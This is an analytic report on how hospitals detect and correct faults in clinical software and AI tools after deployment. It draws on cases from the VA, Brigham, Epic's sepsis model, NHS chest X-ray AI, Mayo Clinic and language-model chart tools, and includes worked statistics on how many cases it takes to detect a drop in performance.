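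These cases support prediction 6, on dependence. The Brigham's engineers could repair the amiodarone alert in their own code in a day, while the VA waited months for its supplier. The VA case also weakens the suggestion that a supplier with many customers will warn them about one another's faults. Customers had been discussing the queue on Cerner's user forum since 2014, and a Cerner leader told the inspectors that every client had such a queue and monitored it. Yet the inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given the VA usable information about the queue before the launch. Cerner later produced a document stating that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that leader and their supervisor both said they had not known of it.

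The VA later paused the rollout for three years to make improvements, and is now moving much faster. It launched the system at six medical centres between October 2020 and March 2024, then at 13 in six months of 2026, according to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, November 2026 testimony by Congress's auditors. It plans 26 more launches in 2027. VA officials said that the four Michigan centres were generally meeting their performance targets, but a survey of user satisfaction was not yet complete. The department had not fully carried out 11 of the auditors' 18 recommendations.

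The association that represents VA doctors and dentists has asked for a pause in the rollout until independent safety reviews and repairs at existing sites are done (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*). A former Oracle employee alleges that the company laid her off for warning supervisors about poor training and unresolved clinical problems (Oliverio, 2026, *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*). If her account is accurate, reporting channels can fail at the supplier as well as at the hospital. Stopping now would also be expensive. The VA has raised the ceiling on Oracle's contract to $27 billion, and auditors are still waiting for the records behind its $56.5 billion estimate of the total cost (Oliverio, 2026, *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B*).

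### What front-line reports catch

Front-line staff and patients exposed the false alerts at the Brigham and the lost orders at Spokane, which supports prediction 5, about a working channel for reports. Staff at three Sydney hospitals describe a similar pattern. Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, interviewed 15 clinicians and ten members of the teams that support the hospitals' record system, also a Cerner product. They asked about system-related errors, mistakes that could hardly happen on paper, such as choosing the wrong dose from a drop-down menu.

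Interviewees said that clinicians found most of these errors. Pharmacists noticed them when reviewing prescriptions, and nurses when checking a drug before giving it. A pharmacist on the support team said that nothing in the software would flag such problems, so the team depended on clinicians to report them. After receiving a report, the team could search the records for the same problem elsewhere.

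However, Kinlay and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 493 system-related errors at two hospitals. Staff had detected only 13% of them beforehand. Both findings can be true, because clinicians may find most of the errors that a hospital knows about and still miss most of those that occur. A nurse who checks a prescription can see what the doctor ordered but has to guess what the doctor meant. Staff may also keep quiet about errors because they fear blame or doubt that anyone will act, and Kinlay and colleagues recommend telling them what changed as a result of their reports. Kinlay and colleagues did not measure how often any of these methods worked.

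Weak reporting made the problem worse at the Brigham. In 2016, Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users often knew about malfunctions that safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of. The hospital has since moved to a commercial record system, but its reporting channel still seems poor. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people there in 2023 and 2024, including 15 clinicians who receive alerts and seven people who help to design or govern them. One of the seven said that users had no way to report what was going right or wrong except a comment box, where most of the remarks were "very angry". Angry remarks can be useful, as the complaint about eye drops was, but only if somebody reads them for signs of a fault.

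The Brigham interviews also show that reporting a bad alert may change little. The hospital's information systems team reviews unpopular alerts every month but retires no more than two out of thousands. It must first consult the committees that approved the alerts, which are often reluctant to give them up. Implementation frameworks tend to overlook this conflict between commitment and scrutiny. The hospital tests new alerts silently for up to a month before anyone sees them, but one team member admitted that maintenance of existing alerts had slipped.

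The interviews come from one hospital, and an email to about 444 clinicians brought only four volunteers, so people with strong feelings about alerts were probably overrepresented. The interviews still suggest a narrower version of prediction 5. A good reporting channel should help a hospital catch faults that somebody can see, such as a false alert or a scan that never takes place, but it will do little about an alert that silently stops, however promptly the hospital responds to its staff.

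The Brigham's monthly review might also miss an alert that has stopped firing. It covers alerts with very low acceptance rates, usually those whose advice clinicians follow no more than 1% of the time. Such an alert has no acceptance rate, so it could easily stay off the list. A simple graph of firings, however, was enough to reveal the lead alert's failure.

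## What happened in early AI deployments?

The Epic sepsis model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat with early antibiotics. Epic offered it as part of its record software, and hundreds of American hospitals were using it by the time outsiders published a large test in 2021. A graph of how often the model issued alerts would not have exposed its faults, because it issued them all the time. The 2021 test and a 2020 study of an eye-screening tool in Thailand are probably the best-known accounts of clinical AI disappointing its users. Both systems have since changed. The English NHS provides a larger and more recent case.

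### A sepsis score and an eye scanner

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis prediction model with patient outcomes across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. At the alert threshold the hospital had chosen, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated promptly.

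Epic objected that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Tuning the threshold can trade missed cases for false alarms, but it cannot improve the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Any hospital with the model had the scores and patient records needed for the same comparison. As far as the published record shows, few made it, so the oversight loop mostly failed at the first step, detection. The hospital that did publish a large test was a university hospital with its own researchers, which fits predictions 1 and 2 (on spare staff and data, and on experience). It had also shown that it could act, because its AI committee switched the alerts off in April 2020, when the pandemic caused a surge in them. Like the unknown queue in Spokane, this case weakens the argument for relying on a supplier with many customers to notice faults, since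 Epic's own figures made the model look better than the hospital's test did.

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. That probably makes the model fit better, but it also gives each hospital more work. In a second Michigan study, published in 2024, the original version did about as well as chance when the researchers counted only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill had come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

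Google's tool for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, had matched specialists in earlier tests but ran into problems in clinics. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics that were trying it. In the first six months, the tool rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as ungradable, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were too bright. Under the study's rules, a patient with an ungradable image had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean missing a day's work. Nurses resented this when they could read the image themselves. Slow internet connections also delayed screening.

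An accuracy figure would have hidden the problem, because images that the tool refuses to grade don't count as errors. The researchers found it by observing the clinics, and they changed the rules so that a specialist looked at rejected images before anybody had to travel. This supports prediction 5, on reports from the front line, although the people listening worked for the supplier. It counts against a simple reading of prediction 6, because the clinics depended entirely on Google, yet the correction came quickly because Google's staff were there. Few deployers can expect such attention from a supplier that isn't studying them. A later study in Thailand, published in 2022, followed more than 7,600 patients and found that the tool caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, against 85% for specialists reading the same images.

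### England's chest imaging programme

In 2023, NHS England set aside £21 million for AI tools that read chest X-rays and CT scans, mainly to find lung cancer sooner. The money went to 12 imaging networks (regional groups of hospitals) covering 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, the NHS organisations that run general hospitals. The tools could mark suspicious areas on an image, and most networks also wanted them to move urgent cases up the queue, but a person still made every diagnosis.

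Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) used the NASSS framework to evaluate the first phase in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. They conducted 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. Ten of the 12 networks took part. Of the other two, one had joined the programme late and one was having serious difficulty, so the study probably understates the difficulties networks had.

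The programme fell behind almost at once.

| Milestone | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
| First use with patients | December 2023 | Spring 2024 |
| Trusts using a tool | 66 | 24 by November 2024; 43 by June 2025 |

Procurement caused some of the delay. Sixteen suppliers bid and two won contracts, and several of the losing bidders disputed the decisions or threatened legal action. Members of the selection panels told the evaluators that they were not confident in their knowledge of AI or their ability to tell the bids apart. Suppliers had sent them large amounts of documentation, some of it too technical to use, and the diagrams of how a tool would connect to local systems did not match the systems the networks had described. A panel that cannot assess a supplier's claims before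 signing a contract will find it no easier to assess the supplier's explanation of a fault later. Networks whose leaders had experience of buying AI shared their documents and questions with the others, which modestly supports prediction 2.

There was more delay inside the trusts, which used different radiology systems, so staff often had to connect the same tool to each one separately. One network avoided this because it had already standardised its systems. Another used the programme to standardise, which may help it later but delayed its AI. This is the complexity in prediction 4, although it came much more from the hospitals than from the software.

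Each trust also had its own safety forms, and many trusts could not or would not accept another's. Some approval committees met infrequently. In one trust, the clinical safety officer joined a project meeting and went through the hazards with the team, which sped up approval. This evidence doesn't directly test prediction 3, which is about the power to stop a system after it has been approved, but a committee that takes weeks to approve a tool is unlikely to suspend it quickly.

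The trusts did some things well. Teams tested tools on old images and ran them for a time in "shadow mode", with nobody acting on the results. Staff learned to finish their own reading of an image before opening the AI's, which should limit the tendency to defer to it. One trust found that someone without training could still open the AI's reading, because its imaging system did not control individual users' access. The trust settled on a written log of who had been trained, and recognised that this would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where more people use the system and the users change more often.

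### The data the networks could not supply

NHS England wanted evidence that the tools helped, so it required data from before the launch and at intervals afterwards, and made the release of funds conditional on the first set. Seven networks struggled to supply the data quickly. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), a fuller report on the same phase, reports that eight of 11 networks submitted baseline data (the earlier paper lists 12 networks in the programme).

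Trusts had difficulty finding out whether patients whose X-rays the AI classified as normal later turned out to have cancer, mostly because the relevant records were in separate systems. The radiology system records when an X-ray was taken and reported on, a national registry holds cancer diagnoses, and another hospital system holds emergency visits. An analyst has to link these records, and many trusts had neither an analyst nor the means to link them automatically. One network gathered the data centrally to spare its trusts the work.

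Ramsay and colleagues suggest a more direct check: following up cases where the AI and the human reader disagreed. Staff read each image first, so the programme was constantly producing such disagreements. At the training sessions the evaluators watched, suppliers showed staff how to record whether they agreed with the AI. But the evaluators warn that disagreements are hard to capture in live use. They also note that hospitals adjust the AI's threshold in the early months so that it doesn't send more people for CT scans than the scanners can take. A rise or fall in flagged X-rays may therefore reflect a threshold change rather than drift, and an analyst who doesn't know about the change could confuse the two.

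The second phase looked at the tools in use. Its findings came out in March 2026, and three of the evaluators describe them in Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026). Where the evaluators could measure it, the AI had prioritised about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer. Suspected cancers were more likely than less urgent images to get a report within 24 hours. Staff liked the tools and found them reassuring, and patients were broadly positive. The tools also appeared to be cost-effective, with lower overall costs and better health than before, although the health gain was negligible and the trusts' spending records had notable gaps.

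After the launch, some trusts followed up more patients and others fewer, and it wasn't clear why. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, who worked on the quantitative side, was most surprised by "just how poorly equipped many trusts are" to monitor the effects. He was also surprised that this was "seemingly" not a factor in deciding which sites got funding. He hedged that remark and was speaking as an outside evaluator, so it doesn't prove that NHS England ignored the matter. His remarks are consistent with the rule about baseline data, because a trust can assemble one set of figures by hand to release a payment and still be unable to produce them every month.

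The evaluators planned to choose the three trusts for close study partly because they were likely to have good data (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*). If the evaluators kept to this plan, the typical trust in the programme is probably worse off than the trusts that supplied the 90% figure.

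This is the best support so far for prediction 1. The loop broke at detection, and it would also have broken at the last step, because checking a correction requires the same data as detection. However, the evaluators mostly asked whether trusts could measure the benefits of AI, such as shorter waits. A trust that could not measure these might still notice that its tool had begun to miss collapsed lungs. But it would have to notice through its radiologists, who have no way of seeing a pattern across thousands of images. Staff satisfaction would not reveal the problem either, because people can find a tool reassuring even when it is not working.

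### Faster reports, same diagnosis

A 90% success rate in moving suspicious images up the queue could benefit patients, and a separate trial tested whether it did. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied 93,326 chest X-rays that GPs and other primary care staff had requested at five NHS trusts. The AI analysed images every day but reordered the queue only on randomly chosen days.

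| Median time from X-ray | Queue not reordered | Queue reordered |
|---|---|---|
| To report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

Reports came 13 hours sooner, but patients waited just as long for a CT scan. The two-day difference in time to diagnosis could easily have been due to chance. Woznitza and colleagues think that hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the quicker reports, and they recommend that hospitals installing such tools for X-rays from primary care leave out the queue-ordering function. Sherlaw-Johnson observed that trusts did better where CT scanners were not overstretched, which is consistent with this explanation.

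The trial matters for oversight because the tool did what its buyers had asked. A dashboard of prioritised images or reporting times would have shown no problem at any point. Only someone who followed patients as far as the scanner could have learned that prioritising images made no difference to them, and that requires linked data, which many trusts lack.

In the same trial, the AI and the radiology report disagreed about 28,261 X-rays, or 30%. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and recommended action in 4,994, about one in five. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which seems to include 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.) Of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, 53 had X-rays that the AI had called abnormal and the radiology report had called normal. Their median wait for a diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both had found something abnormal. For another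 22 patients, only the radiology report had called the X-ray abnormal. The AI could therefore be useful as a second reader. But if each review took three minutes, which is a guess, the experts would have spent about 1,300 hours on reviews, about four-fifths of it on X-rays that needed no action.

In June 2026, three months after both sets of findings, ministers promised £20 million to take the X-ray tools to every English trust by 2029. The UK government's announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, calls the technology proven and credits it with a faster diagnosis or all-clear for more than four million people. As evidence, it says radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, against eight days previously "for the most complex cases". As worded, this compares an average with a figure for hard cases. The before-and-after comparison also doesn't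 separate the AI's effect from that of other changes, such as new reporting codes and reorganised services, which Ramsay and colleagues had found were already cutting backlogs at some sites before the AI went live.

Ministers could reasonably answer that they are mainly buying a second check, which the trial gives some support for, and that waiting for perfect data would leave half the country without it. But their announcement did not say whether trusts would have to show that they can monitor the tools, and the remaining trusts may well be less prepared than those that volunteered first. Across the programme, the evaluators had found a problem and partly explained it, and the weak step was the decision. One trust in the evaluation also had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt, which was a practical warning.

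### Who pays for the checking

Deployers may have to do a lot of work before they can trust an AI tool that is already on sale. Vestre Viken Health Trust, a Norwegian hospital group, bought BoneView, which looks for fractures on X-rays, in Norway's first large-scale use of a commercial AI algorithm in health care. Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues followed the project from 2020 to 2024 and conducted 63 interviews for *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool* (2026). They found that the product was not ready to use off the shelf and needed extensive validation. Radiographers were also reluctant to take on new duties without training and extra pay.

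No step of the loop is known to have broken at the Norwegian health trust. The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Implementing commercial AI for Radiology in a Norwegian health trust* reports that introducing AI can improve patient flow, clinical processes and staff skills. However, the imaging department bore the cost, while most of the benefit went to emergency rooms and patients. Monitoring is likely to follow the same pattern. If the tool begins to miss fractures, emergency doctors and their patients suffer, but the images and the expertise to investigate are in the imaging department, which has already paid for everything else. Prediction 1 should therefore be about which departments have spare staff, because a hospital can have plenty of analysts in total but none in the department that would need them.

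Severinsen and colleagues also repeatedly saw work routines develop and users' expectations change over time, but found that NASSS had no proper place for either. Both affect oversight, because a routine that works for checking a tool in its first month may not suit how people use it in its third year.

### Complaints with nowhere to go

At a large public hospital in Brisbane, users had a lot of feedback on their AI tool but few ways to give it. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) follows the hospital's use of a commercial tool that marks possible abnormalities on chest CT scans. The researchers conducted 16 interviews in the year before the launch, nine during an eight-week rollout and 18 in the year after. Four radiologists had tried the tool in 2021 and liked it.

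The wider staff were less impressed. One registrar called the AI's approach "splatter", and a consultant complained that it had circled faecal matter in a patient's bowel. Others said it added too many images and tables to scroll through. Some users found it useful as a final check on complicated scans, and favourable comments like this became more common over time. But one consultant described it as clutter and usually ignored it.

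Naicker and colleagues counted 56 barriers in the interviews before the tool's launch, 55 during the rollout and 82 afterwards. Because the number of interviews differed between stages, rates are easier to compare. Barriers rose from 3.5 per interview before launch to 6.1 during the rollout, then fell to 4.6 afterwards. Favourable factors rose from 1.1 per interview to 1.6 and then 1.8. These counts are only a rough guide, because they depend on how talkative people are and how finely the researchers divide their remarks.

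Staff in Brisbane noticed faults, at least visible ones. The loop failed between the first step and the second because complaints did not reach people who could look for the cause. Before the launch, a consultant said, "I don't know of a way for me to feed that back." Afterwards, staff described radiologists, technicians and the supplier as working separately, and a radiographer said that most radiographers had not been told about the tool. Naicker and colleagues' summary table lists structured monitoring as emerging after the launch, but their text describes monitoring as reactive throughout. Perhaps the hospital set up some monitoring that most of the interviewees never saw, which for prediction 5 would be almost as bad as having none.

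Two small remarks in the interviews are more alarming than the complaints about clutter. A registrar said the AI's output was "not always there", so one had to remember to look for it. A consultant had started holding finished reports for hours in case the output arrived late. A colleague who ignores the tool would not notice that the AI images were missing from a scan.

The case also gives some support to prediction 6. When asked about connecting the supplier's software to the hospital's reporting system, a consultant said that the department did not have that capacity. Users instead reordered their tasks or skipped the prompts they thought least useful. These workarounds made the tool bearable for the individuals who used them, which removed a reason to get it fixed.

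### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

General-purpose chat tools, which write text in reply to whatever staff type, are harder to oversee than the single-purpose systems described so far because no list of their uses exists in advance. In January 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs published a preliminary memorandum on two such tools that the department had authorised for use with patients' health information. Inspectors found that the department's health service had no formal mechanism for identifying, tracking or resolving the tools' risks. The officials in charge of the tools had not coordinated with the department's National Center for Patient Safety.

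That is a failure at the first step, and it supports prediction 5. A doctor who catches an invented drug allergy in a draft note can correct the note, but unless somebody collects such reports, nobody will learn whether the same thing happened in four other hospitals that week. The failure also complicates prediction 2. Veterans Affairs has investigated errors systematically for decades, and it had recently seen from the unknown queue in Spokane what can happen when nobody watches a system. But the office approving the chat tools was not the one with that experience.

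## What does effective monitoring involve, and who can afford it?

Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has published an unusually practical account of monitoring, *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026). Mayo's radiology department formed a team in 2019 to put algorithms written in-house into daily use. The team monitors 17 of them, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline or measure organs, arteries and other structures on scans. Because Mayo is both supplier and deployer, its engineers can read the logs and change the software without asking another company.

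### Daily, weekly and yearly checks at Mayo

Every day, software emails IT staff if an algorithm crashes or uses too much memory. Staff who see a wrong result can file a ticket. The IT team then investigates the cause and tells them when it has fixed the problem.

Every week, the team checks how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed, and whether the scans and patients still resemble those it was developed on. The team plots the run counts on control charts, graphs with upper and lower limits based on counts from earlier years. A count outside the limits needs an explanation. The team also gets an alert when images arrive from a new model of scanner.

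The team reviews each algorithm once a year, as the department's AI committee requires, using all of this data and the opinions of the algorithm's users.

Two algorithms' run counts fell to zero without producing an error, because the algorithms were receiving no images. The team noticed both failures from a weekly email of run counts and from the control charts. Similarly, at the Brigham, a graph of how often an alert fired revealed that the alert had stopped working.

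One of the two algorithms maps nerve tracts in the brain from MRI scans and normally runs about 29 times a week. Mayo's software uses the labels on each set of images to route it to an algorithm. The team found that no images with the expected label were arriving, and learned from the MRI technologists that the label had changed. IT support staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until the team rewrote the routing rule.

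The other algorithm outlined the prostate for radiotherapy planning and ran about 32 times a week. In this case the scanners were still producing correctly labelled images, but the algorithm's original sponsor thought recent changes to the technical architecture had cut it off. The sponsor also pointed out that Mayo already had another model that could do the job. The team formally withdrew the old one, which freed computing capacity and removed the risk of confusing the two models.

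A week with no runs is easy to interpret when an algorithm normally runs 30 times a week. But three of Mayo's algorithms run only three or four times a week. If suitable scans arrive at random, an algorithm that averages three runs a week will have no runs in about one week in 20, or two or three times a year, even when it is working properly.

Another fault took much longer to explain. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the neck and brain kept crashing, and the specialists who relied on it filed tickets. Without its output, their median time to prepare a case rose from 19 minutes to 44. The tickets looked like separate problems until an analyst examined a year of data for the 2024 annual review. Most of the crashes involved a new type of CT scanner because it often produced large images and thin slices, which the algorithm could not handle. The algorithm sometimes ran for over an hour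 before crashing. The team stopped sending it such images and developed a new model.

None of the faults that Cook and colleagues report was a gradual loss of accuracy. Counting runs can't detect that kind of fault, because an algorithm can run on schedule and still draw its outlines in the wrong place. The team relies on the people who look at the output to notice such errors, but for nine of the 17 algorithms it keeps no formal record of whether they accepted or rejected the output.

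Mayo also started late. Monitoring began in earnest in spring 2024, five years after the team was formed, when 11 of the algorithms were already in full use. Before then, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing. Other large centres have a similar history. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) found that most of the institutions covered by its interviews monitored ad hoc. The chief medical informatics officer of one major academic centre recalled that "about five years ago, we weren’t monitoring anything".

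### Working, accurate and useful

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) sets out three things to monitor at Stanford Health Care: system integrity, performance and impact. System integrity means that the software is running without errors and that changes to other hospital systems have not disrupted it. Performance means that the output is still accurate as practice and data change. Impact means that clinicians and patients still benefit. Mayo's two zeros were failures of system integrity. In the English X-ray trial, the tool worked properly but failed on impact, because faster reports did not lead to faster diagnoses.

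Stanford's monitoring plans specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act if the measurements change, and what that person should do. The last two are steps in the oversight loop that a dashboard leaves out. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost of monitoring are a problem for health systems with limited resources, and that people in a complex organisation may disagree about what counts as success.

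In Britain, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) similarly advises hospital departments to list their AI tools, decide what to monitor, collect the data and act on problems. The college groups what to monitor under people (whether staff use the tool as intended), process (whether the tool handles all the right images promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate). One named person should be responsible and report regularly to the clinical director. This is close to prediction 3, although the college does not say that this person can switch a tool off.

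The college's examples show how much a routine update can change an AI tool's results. At one breast screening site, an upgrade to the mammography software tripled the share of women the AI flagged for recall, to nearly 50%. Staff noticed, and a new threshold for the upgraded software brought the rate back to normal. In another case, a supplier updated a tool that measures lung nodules, and the old and new versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of scans. For about a fifth of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change their follow-up.

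Duke University's hospital built monitoring into Sepsis Watch, its own sepsis prediction system, before the launch in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes two monitoring pages. One checked the connection to the record system. The other displayed daily and weekly counts and averages of the model's inputs and outputs. Such a display would expose a missing lactate code within days. Nurses could report problems through a two-minute survey on their Sepsis Watch tablet. A committee of nurses, doctors and administrators received weekly reports and approved every change. During the six-month pilot the system was available 99.34% of the time, which works out to about 29 hours of downtime.

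### How many cases it takes

Performance is harder to monitor than integrity because a hospital needs to know which patients really had the condition. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it catches 90% of real cases, and this falls to 80%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of confirmed cases it needs is approximately

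n = [(1.645√(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842√(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1]² ≈ 69.

The two square roots measure how much the results vary by chance before and after the fall. The figure 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, 0.842 sets the chance of detection at 80%, and the 0.1 at the end is the size of the fall. Among 69 cases, the hospital should expect the tool to miss about seven if it is working normally and about 14 if it has deteriorated. With far fewer cases, the ranges of likely results overlap too much to tell apart.

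| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Wait with 5 cases a month | Wait with 100 cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 19 | 4 months | 6 days |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 14 months | 3 weeks |
| 90% to 85% | 252 | Over 4 years | 11 weeks |

Some hospitals see enough cases quickly. Duke's emergency department had 1,377 patients with sepsis in the six months that Sendak and colleagues used as a baseline. At that rate, it would see 69 in about nine days. A hospital with five cases a month can't reach 69 any sooner by hiring analysts or buying a better dashboard.

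The number of patients harmed before detection is the same in both hospitals. The faulty tool misses about seven more patients than it should over 69 cases, whether those cases take three weeks or 14 months to accumulate. But if 20 small hospitals used the same tool without pooling their cases, each would miss about seven extra patients before noticing the fault, or about 140 in all.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the hospital knows the tool's original sensitivity exactly. If it has to estimate that sensitivity from its own patients, it needs about 157 cases from before the sensitivity fell and 157 from after, which would take the small hospital more than five years. It also has to find the cases that the tool missed, usually by linking its results to later diagnoses, which many English trusts could not do.

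Frequent testing also produces false alarms, and somebody has to investigate each one. A hospital that tested 17 tools every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, would get about ten a year.

Hospitals can get faster but less certain evidence from data they already have. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend separate statistical tests for a change in the data and a fall in performance, using methods that need few confirmed cases. Hospitals can detect a change in a model's inputs or alert rate without any confirmed cases. When the mammography AI's recall rate tripled, a few dozen scans would probably have been enough to show it.

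A department can also track disagreements between the AI and the radiologist without waiting for a final diagnosis. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of a disagreement rate that rises from 3% to 8%. By the same formula, a department could detect that rise in about 104 readings. Somebody would still have to look at the images to tell whether the AI or the radiologist got worse.

Another approach is to flag doubtful results one at a time. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes a set of additional models that estimate how far to trust an AI's reading of a brain scan and warn the clinician when confidence is low. This could help a small hospital because it doesn't depend on accumulating cases, although the additional models also need checking.

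### When a useful model looks broken

Even with enough cases, a hospital can misread the results if staff act on the model's predictions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ward patients will deteriorate unless somebody intervenes. A model flags 180 patients, including 90 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 90% and half of its alerts are correct.

Suppose that doctors treat everyone the model flags and prevent half of the 90 deteriorations. The hospital's records will show 45 flagged patients who deteriorated and ten whom the model missed. Sensitivity calculated from these records is 45 out of 55, or 82%, and only a quarter of alerts appear correct, even though the model's predictions have not changed. If treatment improves and prevents 80% of the deteriorations, apparent sensitivity falls to 64%.

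The reverse is more dangerous. If tired staff start ignoring the alerts, the preventable deteriorations return and the model's measured sensitivity rises back to 90%. An analyst who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model had recovered, although it no longer helped anyone.

Retraining on such data can make a model worse, because it learns that patients with obvious warning signs usually turn out fine. Sendak and colleagues list this feedback as a limitation of Sepsis Watch, which may prompt treatment for patients who then never develop sepsis. They say any retraining will have to account for this feedback, and that researchers are still working out how.

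A silent trial avoids the problem because nobody acts on the predictions, but a hospital can't keep useful warnings from staff indefinitely. The hospital can also measure what staff do. Duke's weekly reports tracked whether patients received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. Before the launch, 51% of emergency patients with sepsis had received all three. A fall in that figure would prompt someone to find out whether the model was inaccurate or staff were ignoring it.

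How much this matters depends on the tool. A fracture stays visible on the original X-ray after a broken wrist is treated, so a hospital can check a fracture detector against that image years later. Mayo's algorithms mostly measure what is already on a scan, which makes them easier to monitor than a score that predicts future events.

### Language models and agents

Duke's record search tool, Scout, uses language models to answer questions about a patient's chart and cites a source for each claim. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted 80,465 tasks in 11 months, with 46,485 different prompts, too many for any hospital to write a monitoring plan for each.

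A manual review of 187 of Scout's claims during an earlier trial found no fabrications. That is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 1.6%. At that rate, there would have been nearly 1,300 fabrications over the 11 months, even if each task produced only one claim.

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that hospitals should monitor capabilities instead of tasks. A conventional model learns one task from a defined group of patients, so its builders expect it to get worse as patients change. A general-purpose language model never learned from the hospital's patients, and its behaviour changes for other reasons, such as outdated knowledge, longer records, different prompts, or an update the supplier did not announce.

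Under their proposal, a hospital would group all tasks that depend on the same ability. Discharge summaries, notes drafted from recorded consultations and instructions for patients all require summarising. In their imagined example, each task produces a few reports of missing information, too few to mean much alone. Together, the reports show that the model omits information when its input exceeds a certain length. The hospital then shortens the input for all three tasks.

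Grouping tasks speeds up detection if they all get worse, but slows it if only one does. Suppose that 2% of summaries omit something important and the rate doubles to 4%. By the detection formula, reviewers would need to read about 390 summaries to notice. At ten a week, that would take 39 weeks for a single task. Combining three tasks, with ten summaries a week from each, would cut this to 13 weeks if all three got worse. If only one did, the combined rate would rise to just 2.7%, and detection would take about 100 weeks. A hospital that groups its tasks should therefore also keep separate counts, especially for dangerous uses. Kellogg and colleagues agree that some high-risk uses need their own monitoring.

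No hospital has yet tested the proposal, which relies heavily on a second language model to judge the first one's output. This costs much less than having clinicians do it, but people still have to audit the model's judgments. Staff may also use language models for purposes they never report, and no central team can monitor those uses.

Some failures of language-model tools are large enough for a modest check to catch. UW Health in Wisconsin used dashboards and weekly reviews to monitor an AI scribe, which drafts notes from recorded consultations. After a template change, the accuracy of the scribe's diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35% (Wang and Wang, 2026, *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*). The team redesigned the template and retrained users. A reviewer who read a dozen or so notes before and after the change would very likely have noticed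 the drop.

Changing the underlying model can also have large effects. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of Hyperscribe, an agent that turns recorded consultations into entries in the patient's chart. The first four had median scores of 83% to 84%. The score rose to about 95% when the developers switched to newer language models, a bigger change than any from rewriting prompts. A hospital that doesn't know when its supplier switches models can't assume that the next switch will also be an improvement.

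Agents carry out several steps, such as searching a record, using other software and writing an entry. If the entry is wrong, the fault could be in the language model, the search, the instructions or one of the other programs. Kellogg and colleagues expect this to make the causes of errors harder to find. Designers can reduce this difficulty by limiting what an agent does. During the study period, Scout worked on one patient and one task at a time and kept no memory between tasks. Hyperscribe can take only certain kinds of action in the chart, and it records its intermediate steps.

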